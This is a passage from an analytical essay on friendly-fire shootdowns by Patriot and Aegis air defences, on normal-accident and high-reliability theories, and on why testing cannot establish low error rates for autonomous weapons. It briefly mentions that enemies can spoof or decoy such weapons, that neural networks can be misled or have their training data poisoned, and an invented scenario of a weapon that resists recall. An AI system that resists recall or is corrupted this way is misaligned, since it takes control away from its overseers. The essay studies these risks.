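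The figure in the last row is rough. The panel does not show its calculations, and it gives the number of batteries as 60 in one place and as up to 40 American and 22 allied in another. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. Most flights probably came near only a few batteries, though one battery could observe the same flight repeatedly.

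The 18 per cent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 50 per cent.

The risk per flight, which would matter most to a pilot, was small. But an officer deciding whether to trust a Patriot's target identification needs to know what share of engagements were mistaken, and that share was high. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Even a very accurate classifier will produce a large share of false alarms when almost everything it classifies is friendly. For only 1 per cent of engagements to be mistaken, with the same nine enemy missiles, the Patriots could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in roughly 450,000 flights, a rate about 22 times lower than the actual one.

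Scharre uses these numbers to argue that rare failures add up, but people could have lowered the chance of failure in each encounter. The encounters were also not independent, because a broken transponder stays broken for the whole flight and every battery that queries the aircraft will get no answer.

### Which causes could somebody have removed?

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Known and uncorrected** | Poor performance of Mode 4 IFF; reliance on highly automated operation around friendly aircraft | Reliance on the automatic mode around friendly aircraft |
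| **Preventable by training or better procedures** | Crews taught to fire early and trust the computer; overly broad classification rules; missing codes; return routes | An order to "ready" while batteries were in automatic mode; reports that reinforced one another unchecked |
| **Hard to foresee** | A transponder failure with no cockpit warning | The phantom track, if there was one; the interceptor finding a nearby jet |

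The evidence of neglect is strongest for IFF. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, which was "not exactly a surprise" because it had done the same in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. UPI (2003) also reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

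But the known weakness of Mode 4 may not have caused the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Scharre quotes the panel's complaint to explain that shootdown, while the British inquiry found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working and that the fault was in the aircraft. A general repair of Mode 4 would not necessarily have fixed a failed power supply. The British later recommended two cheaper measures that might well have caught the failure: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and a test of each aircraft's IFF with a ground or air controller after take-off.

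The army had also taught the crews to trust the machine. Its own investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and its board of inquiry faulted training that rewarded "rote drills" over critical thinking. Researchers have found a similar tendency, called automation bias, in many other settings, but here instructors had encouraged it. The Defense Science Board points out that such trust would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq, nine missiles came in over 30 days, among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The panel wanted more control for operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

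### A system accident or a neglected defect?

Scharre describes the Tornado's loss as the simultaneous failure of three "separate, independent systems": target identification, IFF and the human in the loop. He argues that any one or two of these failures would have been manageable. The British board's findings don't support the word "independent". The Patriot's computer used failure to answer an IFF query as one criterion for classifying an object as hostile, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the misclassification. The crew then relied on that classification, so one failed transponder disabled, or helped to disable, all three safeguards.

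This resembles the common-mode failures that Perrow described, which helps Scharre's case. But anyone who read the classification rules could have seen the dependence, which weakens his case. An engineer could have asked what would happen if a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descended towards a battery. The coalition had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but they were useless to a crew who did not know about the failure. The Tornado shootdown therefore looks more like neglect than a system accident in the strict sense.

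The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example of a system accident. A new precaution, an old operating mode, an ambiguous order and a mistaken track combined in a way the people involved did not understand at the time. But anyone who knew the batteries were in automatic mode could have worked out what an order to "ready" would do. The interceptor's final turn towards the jet, if Hawley's account is correct, is the part that nobody could reasonably have planned for.

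Hawley holds both views. He says that the shootdowns did not surprise him and were "incidents waiting to happen", but also that they must count as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. These views can fit together because, he writes, specialists in human error are very weak at predicting when and how often such mistakes will happen but very good at predicting what kinds will. After the war he gave the leader of the army's inquiry his 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is reporting praise for his own warning, and a general paper about people and automation can hardly have foreseen a phantom track near Karbala. But an army doesn't need to know the exact sequence of events in advance to train its crews better or keep a weapon out of automatic mode.

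The shootdowns could be stopped, but this weakened the defence against missiles. After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. The Patriots never fired again in that war. Hawley says that waiting for approval would often have made them too slow against a ballistic missile, and that it was lucky no more came.

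It is harder to say whether the army could have made the Patriot safe while keeping it useful. In 2016 Scharre wrote that the army had since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. A year later Hawley was less satisfied. Trainees now practised similar scenarios and learned to question the computer's classifications, but courses had not become substantially longer and operators still changed jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. This could mean that some such accidents cannot be prevented, or just that the army never fully fixed its training and staffing. *Machine Failing* looks for an earlier cause in how the army bought the software.

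### Shootdowns since 2024

Air defences other than the Patriot have also fired on friendly aircraft. In 2024 a German frigate fired at an American MQ-9 drone. That December, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire on it.

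The *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking and engaging targets, but the ship's captain made the decision to shoot, so in the report's terms these were semi-autonomous engagements. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the navy's investigation, which judged the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The navy relieved the captain of command about a month later.

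Several of the causes resembled those found by the 2003 inquiries. The ship's IFF had failed on and off during the deployment, but the people on watch that night did not know it wasn't working. The data link that should have shown them friendly aircraft had gone down repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites the lack of joint training as one of the causes. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

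Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The navy then found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Of these cases, this one most strongly supports the view that calling an accident "unavoidable" can conceal neglect. It also shows that a human decision to fire offers little protection when the human is relying on the same faulty information as the machine.

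Two cases from the 2026 war with Iran are weaker evidence about automation. On 1 March, US Eastern time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible, which would mean that a pilot fired. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now intends to use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". Central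 Command was still investigating.

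## Can disciplined organisations prevent system accidents?

Most of the causes of the Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns could have been removed in advance, so a careful enough organisation might be able to remove nearly all such causes. Some researchers think a few organisations already come close. These high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and the deck crews of aircraft carriers, run hazardous technology with very few accidents. According to *Army of None*, they employ highly trained people who expect failures and learn from near misses.

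The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this research with Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents with American nuclear weapons. He called high-reliability theory the optimistic view and normal accident theory the pessimistic one. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons now encounter the dispute in his terms. *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016), a talk at a UNIDIR event in Geneva, included Sagan's table of the differences, which runs roughly as follows.

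| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priority of safety** | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other aims |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| **Decentralisation** | People on the spot should decide, so that they can react to surprises | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones |
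| **Culture** | Shared habits lead operators to respond alike and well | The necessary discipline and isolation conflict with democratic values |
| **Training** | Constant practice and simulation keep people ready | Nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined, or what is too dangerous to try |
| **Learning** | People learn by trial and error | People deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history |

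The two sides are closer than Sagan's labels suggest. The optimists promise very few accidents rather than none, and Perrow never said that accidents had to be frequent, so neither a long safe record nor a single disaster would settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about whether more effort keeps lowering the accident rate or at some point stops helping.

Perrow's argument about decentralisation is probably the hardest to answer. A tightly coupled system leaves no time to confer, so someone at the centre has to fix the response beforehand and everyone has to follow it. In a complex system a fixed response may be wrong, and the people nearest the fault need freedom to work out what is happening. The optimists reply that good organisations switch between central control and local discretion, and that experienced operators know when to bypass a rule. A fully autonomous weapon cannot switch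 in this way, because its programmers fixed the response months or years earlier and nobody on the spot can depart from it.

The objection about culture has less force here, because it questions whether a free society should want such discipline, not whether discipline works, and armed forces already have plenty of it. A better objection is that a strong culture can teach the wrong habit, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003, who were well drilled in trusting the computer.

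Hawley, the army psychologist, gave Scharre a reason to be pessimistic about training that has little to do with unimagined events. The army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, so a commander who makes training harder risks having too few. Hawley called the result a "sham environment" in which crews do well against undemanding scenarios.

### How a backup can cause an accident

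In the simplest case, the optimists are right about redundancy. If a sensor fails once in 100 uses and an equally reliable, independent sensor backs it up, both will fail only once in 10,000 uses. UNIDIR gives the example of a skydiver's reserve parachute.

The calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If some event disables both sensors once in 1,000 uses, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, which is 11 times as often as the designer expected. Backups also add parts and connections, which can break or affect one another and make it harder for an operator to see what the system is doing. UNIDIR notes that aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working correctly, because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what it was doing. The order that put Patriot launchers on standby after the first shootdown was also an extra safeguard, and it helped to cause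 the second shootdown.

People also behave differently when they feel protected. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a crew that believes the computer will catch its mistakes may check less carefully. If so, some of the safety the backup adds is lost.

Weapons have a further problem because, unlike parachutes, they can fail in two opposite ways. An air-defence weapon can miss a real threat or fire at something harmless. Suppose each of two independent sensors makes each mistake once in 100 cases.

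| Rule for firing | Misses a real threat | Fires at something harmless |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fire if either sensor reports a threat | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Fire only if both do | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

The second sensor improves one column at the expense of the other. A captain who expects a missile attack will be tempted to choose the middle row, while passengers on a nearby airliner would prefer the bottom one. Political scientists call the nuclear version of this trade-off the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when a president orders their use and never go off otherwise. Sagan thought no organisation could fully achieve both. Scharre expects a similar dilemma with autonomous weapons, which must find and destroy enemies but spare everyone else.

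### Safety as one aim among several

UNIDIR argues against optimism largely because of this conflict of aims. A commander may value the surprise that radio silence preserves more than an operator's ability to watch a weapon and shut it down. Commanders also don't want their weapons to be too predictable, since an enemy can learn to counter them, but an unpredictable weapon is harder to operate safely.

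Nuclear weapons show how such conflicts can turn out. In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) recounts that scientists at the Sandia laboratory wanted to add safety devices to American warheads in the 1970s, but the US Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its ageing, liquid-fuelled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe, as bargaining chips in talks with the Soviet Union. In 1980 a technician working on a Titan in Arkansas dropped a tool, which pierced the missile and caused a fuel leak. The missile exploded, but its warhead did not.

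Borrie applies this pessimism to autonomous weapons. He told Scharre that with very complex and hazardous systems "we have difficulty [saying] that we can remove the risk" of killing people unintentionally. After describing how such systems fail in other industries, he asked, "Why would autonomous systems be any different?" Despite his pessimism, Borrie does not advocate a pre-emptive ban, according to Scharre.

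Sagan began his book expecting high-reliability theory to explain why no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found so many close calls that he "reluctantly" came to share Perrow's pessimism. In 1961 a B-52 bomber dropped two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina, and only a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating. In 1979 a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the American air-defence headquarters, made officers think that a Soviet attack had begun. In 1980 a faulty computer chip there caused another false alarm. Officers told the national security adviser that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform the president when they discovered the mistake.

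Scharre mentions at least 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and treats them as support for the view that near misses are normal. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the incidents, though dangerous, are little guide to whether complex machines fail in unforeseen ways. Borrie reproduces what appears to be the same list, from the think tank Chatham House, with a cause for each incident. Only four were false alarms about an attack: the two at NORAD, a Soviet technical error in 1983, and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Most of the others were political crises, and the rest include a coup, a spy's false warning and a misread military exercise.

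The four false alarms can also support the optimists, because in each case something else exposed the error. In 1979 the early-warning radars did so by providing a separate source of information, as redundancy should. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by an engineer with nearly 40 years in system safety, credits the safe outcome mostly to very conservative design and warns against putting newer and less trustworthy techniques into nuclear command systems. Borrie compares confidence in the record to the confidence of a turkey that is fed every day until just before Thanksgiving.

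Sagan concluded that those who say organisations can manage nuclear weapons safely for ever should have to prove it. This is a reasonable demand when a single failure could destroy a city. It is less clear how far the demand applies to autonomous weapons, since Scharre allows that some isolated mistakes with them might be tolerable. Sagan also gives evidence that organisations with every reason to be careful still put safety second at times, and this does carry over to autonomous weapons.

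### The submarine record

The optimists' strongest example is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in an accident in 1963. The programme identifies every component that a submarine needs to operate safely. Inspectors check each one against its technical specification when it is installed and at every later inspection or repair. The submarine cannot proceed until any discrepancy is corrected or an appropriate authority approves it.

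Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, one every three years. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. At the earlier rate, the navy would have lost about 13 more submarines by then, and the odds against losing none by luck would have been roughly 600,000 to 1. Scharre slightly overstates this record when he writes that the navy had operated for over half a century without losing any submarine, because the *Scorpion*, which was not certified, sank in 1968.

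Comparing SUBSAFE's record with the old rate overstates the programme's effect, because the old rate includes the primitive boats of the First World War, and submarines would presumably have become safer anyway. Still, technology alone probably doesn't explain the record. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, according to Scharre, so how a navy runs its boats seems to matter a great deal.

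SUBSAFE can help prevent system accidents even though its inspectors check one component at a time and a system accident comes from a combination of faults. If an accident requires three independent faults at once, making each fault ten times rarer makes the accident a thousand times rarer. An organisation can therefore prevent a combination it hasn't foreseen, which is a serious reply to Perrow.

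The method works less well if the specification is wrong. A weld either meets its standard or doesn't, but targeting software can meet every written requirement and still misinterpret a situation that nobody thought to include. SUBSAFE also has an advantage over most safety programmes because safety serves the mission: a submarine that sinks can't fight and takes its own crew with it. When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, they may well be foreign civilians, and the force that launched it loses nothing directly.

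### How Aegis crews handle automatic fire

Aegis, the system that links a warship's radar to its weapons, is a closer comparison because it can fire on its own. A captain can require a person to act before each launch, or can select a mode called Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires at anything that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it. The navy calls these criteria doctrine. The ship's officers and senior sailors draft the doctrine for the expected threats months before a deployment, and the captain approves it. It might allow Aegis to fire by itself at cruise missiles, which leave little time to respond, but not at aircraft.

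When the ship arrives, the crew runs the doctrine with a hardware switch preventing every weapon from firing, to see what the computer would have shot at. Only the captain may activate doctrine for live use, or delegate that power in writing. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. When his sailors demonstrated Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that disabled the weapons and turned it back after each shot. Even by hand, the sailors could launch a missile in under a minute.

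The Patriot's users in 2003 had a handful of modes, governed by rules that other people had written years before. The lieutenant who made the decision in the first shootdown was 22 and fresh from training, whereas Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of a ship. Scharre says that Aegis automation carries out the captain's intent, while the Patriot's carried out its designers' intent.

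Aegis crews learned this caution from a disaster. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Scharre wrote in 2018 that no similar incident had happened in the nearly 30 years since. The shootdown by the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, followed in December 2024. Its watch team had missed the IFF failure, the kind of fault a high-reliability crew is supposed to notice.

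Two shootdowns in 36 years is few for a fleet that grew to more than 80 ships. But both happened during fighting, and most of the years between them were peaceful, so the record is much weaker evidence about combat than its length suggests. High reliability also appears to be something a navy can lose, since the *Gettysburg* had the same type of weapon and belonged to the same navy that Scharre admired.

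### Small communities and open war

The usual objection is that this evidence comes from small, stable and closely watched communities. Submariners and Aegis crews use their equipment every day, and their leaders make safety a priority. Hawley described the navy's Aegis leadership as "absolutely paranoid" about another *Vincennes*. He thought his own service was "too sloppy an organization" for the rigour needed to operate a system like the Patriot, and he was even more pessimistic about some foreign armies. Autonomous weapons could spread to forces with far less money and patience than the US Navy.

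Scharre accepts that careful organisations can run complex weapons with few accidents in peacetime, but he doubts that they can do so with fully autonomous weapons in war. He gives three reasons. First, crews become reliable by seeing the same conditions repeatedly, and most armed forces seldom see war. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, had never practised telling airliners from fighters near a shared airport during a gun battle. Second, the enemy will try to make the weapon fail. Third, people make these organisations reliable, and once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, nobody is there to notice that something looks odd.

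The last point seems right, but it applies only to fully autonomous operation. A supervised weapon can keep a crew like Galluch's. Even with a fully autonomous one, people decide beforehand where to send it and for how long, and they could test it there with its warhead disabled, much as Aegis crews test their doctrine. This would catch an odd local radar signal, but not a trick that the enemy is holding back until war starts.

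How much an army can learn from experience depends on how long the war lasts. In a long war, troops meet the same conditions repeatedly, and an army that studies its mistakes can improve, but only after those mistakes have killed people.

### Flaws that arrive with the software

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that both schools begin too late because they study what armed forces do with a system after receiving it, when designers have already made most of the decisions that matter for safety. He cites research on military aviation mishaps according to which 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions are made in the concept stage.

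The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will use it have little say until near the end. Ding thinks this leads to accidents because the displays confuse users, some flaws stay hidden when nobody asks users how they would work with the system, and testers find others too late to fix cheaply. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

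Ding illustrates this with the Patriot's failure at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly in binary, so a tiny error grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours its clock was wrong by a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The system searched the wrong part of the sky for the missile and never fired. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they didn't believe that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it, though any crew member could have told them that crews did.

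Ding is right that the Dhahran failure was not a normal accident, but Perrow would probably have agreed. One part was defective and people knew why, which makes it a component failure in Perrow's terms. Dhahran is therefore good evidence that procurement can cause deaths, but it doesn't count against Perrow's theory.

The four cases in the main study are the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the *Vincennes* incident, the destroyer *John S. McCain*'s 2017 collision with an oil tanker near Singapore, and the software behind the 2021 airlift from Kabul. For each case, Ding works out what evidence each theory predicts, then looks for it in declassified documents, old online discussions of computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials. He gives most weight to known flaws that came from the way the software was developed, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed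 by training.

On the *Vincennes*, Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pressed in the 1970s for the display to show this. He remembers screaming at his boss about it. He says the navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for one meeting of a few hours. The Pentagon's investigators referred to the ship's captain more than 70 times in their 153-page report and never mentioned RCA.

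The *Vincennes* case also gives Perrow's side some support. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data for a plane that really was descending. This looks like the sort of coincidence Perrow had in mind. Ding replies that developers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers automatically, and that an alert would have dealt with it. That is persuasive for this one feature, but the danger is easier to recognise after an accident that killed 290 people than when writing requirements for an entire warship.

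Ten sailors died in the *McCain* collision. The ship's touch-screen steering had a backup mode in which different stations could take control, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. They were exhausted and poorly trained, which fits high-reliability theory. But the captain had become used to the backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automation. This is a problem for the optimists, who see the freedom to work around procedures as a source of safety. The designers had not consulted the navy's own experts on how people use machines. In a navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

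By contrast, Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users to build the flight-planning tool used in the Kabul evacuation. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool during the 17-day operation, the team fixed it within 12 hours, and the airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people.

These cases show that procurement contributed to several accidents, but not how much. Ding chose three accidents that all involved waterfall software, and one success that involved non-waterfall software for planning flights, not firing weapons. A stronger test would include waterfall systems that never had a serious accident. Aegis comes fairly close, because its developers used the waterfall method and its crews still went from 1988 to 2024 without another disaster like that of the *Vincennes*. This suggests that a careful crew can make up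 for a good deal of bad design, at least in peacetime.

If Ding is even partly right, fewer accidents should be called unavoidable, and the people who could have prevented them include contractors and procurement officials whom investigators rarely question. His argument is probably strongest for fully autonomous weapons. A crew can learn to work around a bad display, but an autonomous weapon has no crew to make up for its flaws, so its developers need to find them earlier, though they won't find them all. Ding accepts that even closely involved users cannot foresee every situation, and he doubts that constant software updates would suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

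### The wider targeting process

Others would rely less on the weapon and more on the decisions around it. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from the American research organisation CNA, argues that before anyone fires, a commander's orders, the rules of engagement, intelligence work and the choice of weapon all limit what can go wrong. He even writes that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, also thinks critics are wrong to judge only the machine's reliability.

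Lewis's evidence comes from Afghanistan, where analysts studied several hundred incidents in which international forces had harmed civilians. They looked for the main causes in each type of operation, such as airstrikes and checkpoints, and recommended changes. Commanders then corrected a weakness that had remained through four earlier versions of their directive. Planners began placing snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less often, and used more surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like. Soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, which in Perrow's terms loosened the coupling. Civilian casualties caused by these forces fell, though Lewis does not say by how much or separate the effect of each change.

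This is the best answer to the claim that organisations can learn only in peacetime. The analysts also found things nobody had expected, for instance that drones in Afghanistan were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. A force could study autonomous weapons in the same way and respond by keeping them out of certain areas or shortening their missions.

But the learning in Afghanistan depended on people who could report what had happened and soldiers who could change what they did the next day. Lewis himself warns that when an autonomous weapon is out of contact, there are fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding and no operator can override it. He also warns that a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one that testers approved. If an autonomous weapon destroys itself in the attack and nobody visits the site, the force may never find out that the weapon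 hit the wrong target.

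## Can the accident rate of an autonomous weapon be known in advance?

Anyone who decides to tolerate a risk needs some idea of its size. With an autonomous weapon, much of that knowledge has to come before the war, since a force may never find out what some of its weapons hit. Testing can provide only some of it, because demonstrating a low accident rate takes a very large number of trials in conditions like those in which the weapon will fight.

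### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers send a weapon past n objects that it should leave alone, and it attacks none of them. If the chance of a wrong attack is p each time, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon makes fewer than one wrong attack in 100 encounters, but they have too few trials to say that it makes fewer than one in 1,000.

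| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial every ten minutes, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 20 million | 60 million | 1,140 years |

The last row shows the accident rate at which a weapon would have only a 5 per cent chance of making any wrong attack over a million encounters.

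The test is also harder to pass than the table suggests. If the weapon makes a single wrong attack, the testers need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. A weapon with an error rate just below 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need an error rate nearly 30 times lower.

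In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made similar calculations for software such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The early bugs were easy to find because they caused failures constantly. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also doubted that running several separately written programs side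 by side would solve the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

Few people would hold a weapon to that standard, though. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 is expensive but possible, and it might be enough for a weapon that armies seldom use. If a force expects 300 encounters over the weapon's service life, 30,000 trials without a wrong attack would put the upper limit on the chance of any wrong attack in service at about 3 per cent, provided the trials are a fair sample of those encounters.

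### The F-22s at the date line

The F-22 had been tested for years before some of the fighters failed near the International Date Line in February 2007. Thomas Christie, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, recalled in Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) that the aircraft had gone through "all kinds of extensive testing" at Edwards air base in California and Nellis air base in Nevada in the late 1990s. More flights at those bases would not have revealed a fault that appears only in the middle of the Pacific.

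According to Time, the jets carried 1.7 million lines of code, none of which dealt with crossing the date line. Navigation and communications failed, and rebooting didn't help. The fighters followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a fix within 48 hours.

FlightGlobal reported 12 jets, while Scharre's account has eight, and the other reports describe a narrower failure than the loss of every onboard computer. The Air Force didn't publicly confirm the date line's role at the time. It told FlightGlobal there had been a navigation software problem and declined to discuss details. The Air Force's own article, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), also mentions only a software issue.

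If the usual explanation is right, this was hardly a system accident, because the gap was in one piece of software and the date line is well known. Christie said it was "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" in such a complex aircraft. Winslow Wheeler, a critic of military spending, thought that the F-22's problems "should have been known and fixed years ago". These views are compatible, because testers could easily have checked this condition, but only if someone had thought of it.

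Christie was more worried about how the F-22 would perform in a war. The Air Force had not tested it under jamming as heavy as what American forces were using against roadside bombs in Iraq. The radars of American warships near Chesapeake Bay had recently overwhelmed the fighters' sensors.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

UNIDIR notes that in war, a weapon's surroundings may change after launch, or an attack may no longer be justified. The enemy will also try to mislead the weapon with jamming, decoys and false signals (spoofing), or by exploiting its predictable behavior. For example, if a drone always attacks the strongest radar signal in an area, someone who notices could put a transmitter next to a rival militia's barracks to draw an attack there.

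Test statistics cannot easily account for an enemy who triggers a fault deliberately, because in a test the triggering conditions come up by chance. Suppose a weapon attacks wrongly whenever it receives a certain radar signal, which occurs naturally in one encounter in 100,000. A test of 30,000 encounters would miss the fault about three times in four. If the enemy discovers the fault and transmits the signal in one encounter in ten, wrong attacks will become 10,000 times as frequent, though the weapon itself has not changed. Its accident rate therefore depends partly on how much the enemy knows.

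Testers should play the part of the enemy, but they can only try tricks that occur to them. Not every countermeasure causes accidents. Jamming mostly protects the enemy's own equipment, and a decoy in an empty field wastes a missile without hurting anyone. An adapting enemy could conceivably make a weapon less dangerous to bystanders. A ministry can't calculate in advance whether the enemy's countermeasures will cause more accidents than they prevent.

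### Programs that learn from examples

Older weapons recognise targets using rules written by people, so an engineer can read those rules, as the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown did. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes such systems as often reliable in predictable settings but poor in new ones. A tester who knows the rules can at least guess where they will fail and focus the trials there.

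Machine learning makes the accident rate harder to know in advance. Scharre points out that even the designers of a neural network may not be able to tell why it gave a particular answer, and he calls some of its mistakes "completely alien to humans". Testers who can't guess where a network will fail have to rely more on running a large number of trials.

The networks that identified static as animals did so with near certainty, so a weapon programmed to hold its fire when confidence is low might still fire at something unfamiliar. People can also create misleading inputs on purpose. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reported in 2019 that training networks on such inputs reduced the problem but that no complete solution was known. It also warned that someone could tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing.

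The usual way of testing these programs can hide the problem. Colijn and Podar explain that developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a part for training and a part for testing. The test images therefore tend to come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training images, and a good score mainly shows that the program can handle similar images. The longer a war lasts, the less it may resemble the original data, for instance because armies change their uniforms. Colijn and Podar give no test results, and they use invented scenarios to illustrate some of their more dramatic dangers, such as a weapon that resists recall. Their point about changing conditions is more plausible because it doesn't require the program to do anything strange.

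For similar reasons, success at recognising objects in pictures only partly carries over to weapons. Scharre wrote in 2016 that programs already did this as well as people, or better, most of the time. But an average score mostly reflects ordinary pictures, while a weapon's accident rate may depend on rare ones. A program that misread 1 picture in 1,000 would err ten times as often as the 1 in 10,000 discussed above. Each error need not cause an accident, because a weapon could compare several images or use another sensor before attacking. But the extra images may not help much if the program misreads the same object in the same way each time.

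Strictly speaking, each software update also creates a new program, so the count of clean trials goes back to zero. If a developer changes the targeting software every month, no version will be in use long enough to complete the seven-month test in the table. The testers could assume that the new version behaves like the old one, but their estimate would then rest partly on that assumption.

### Rival programs in the stock market

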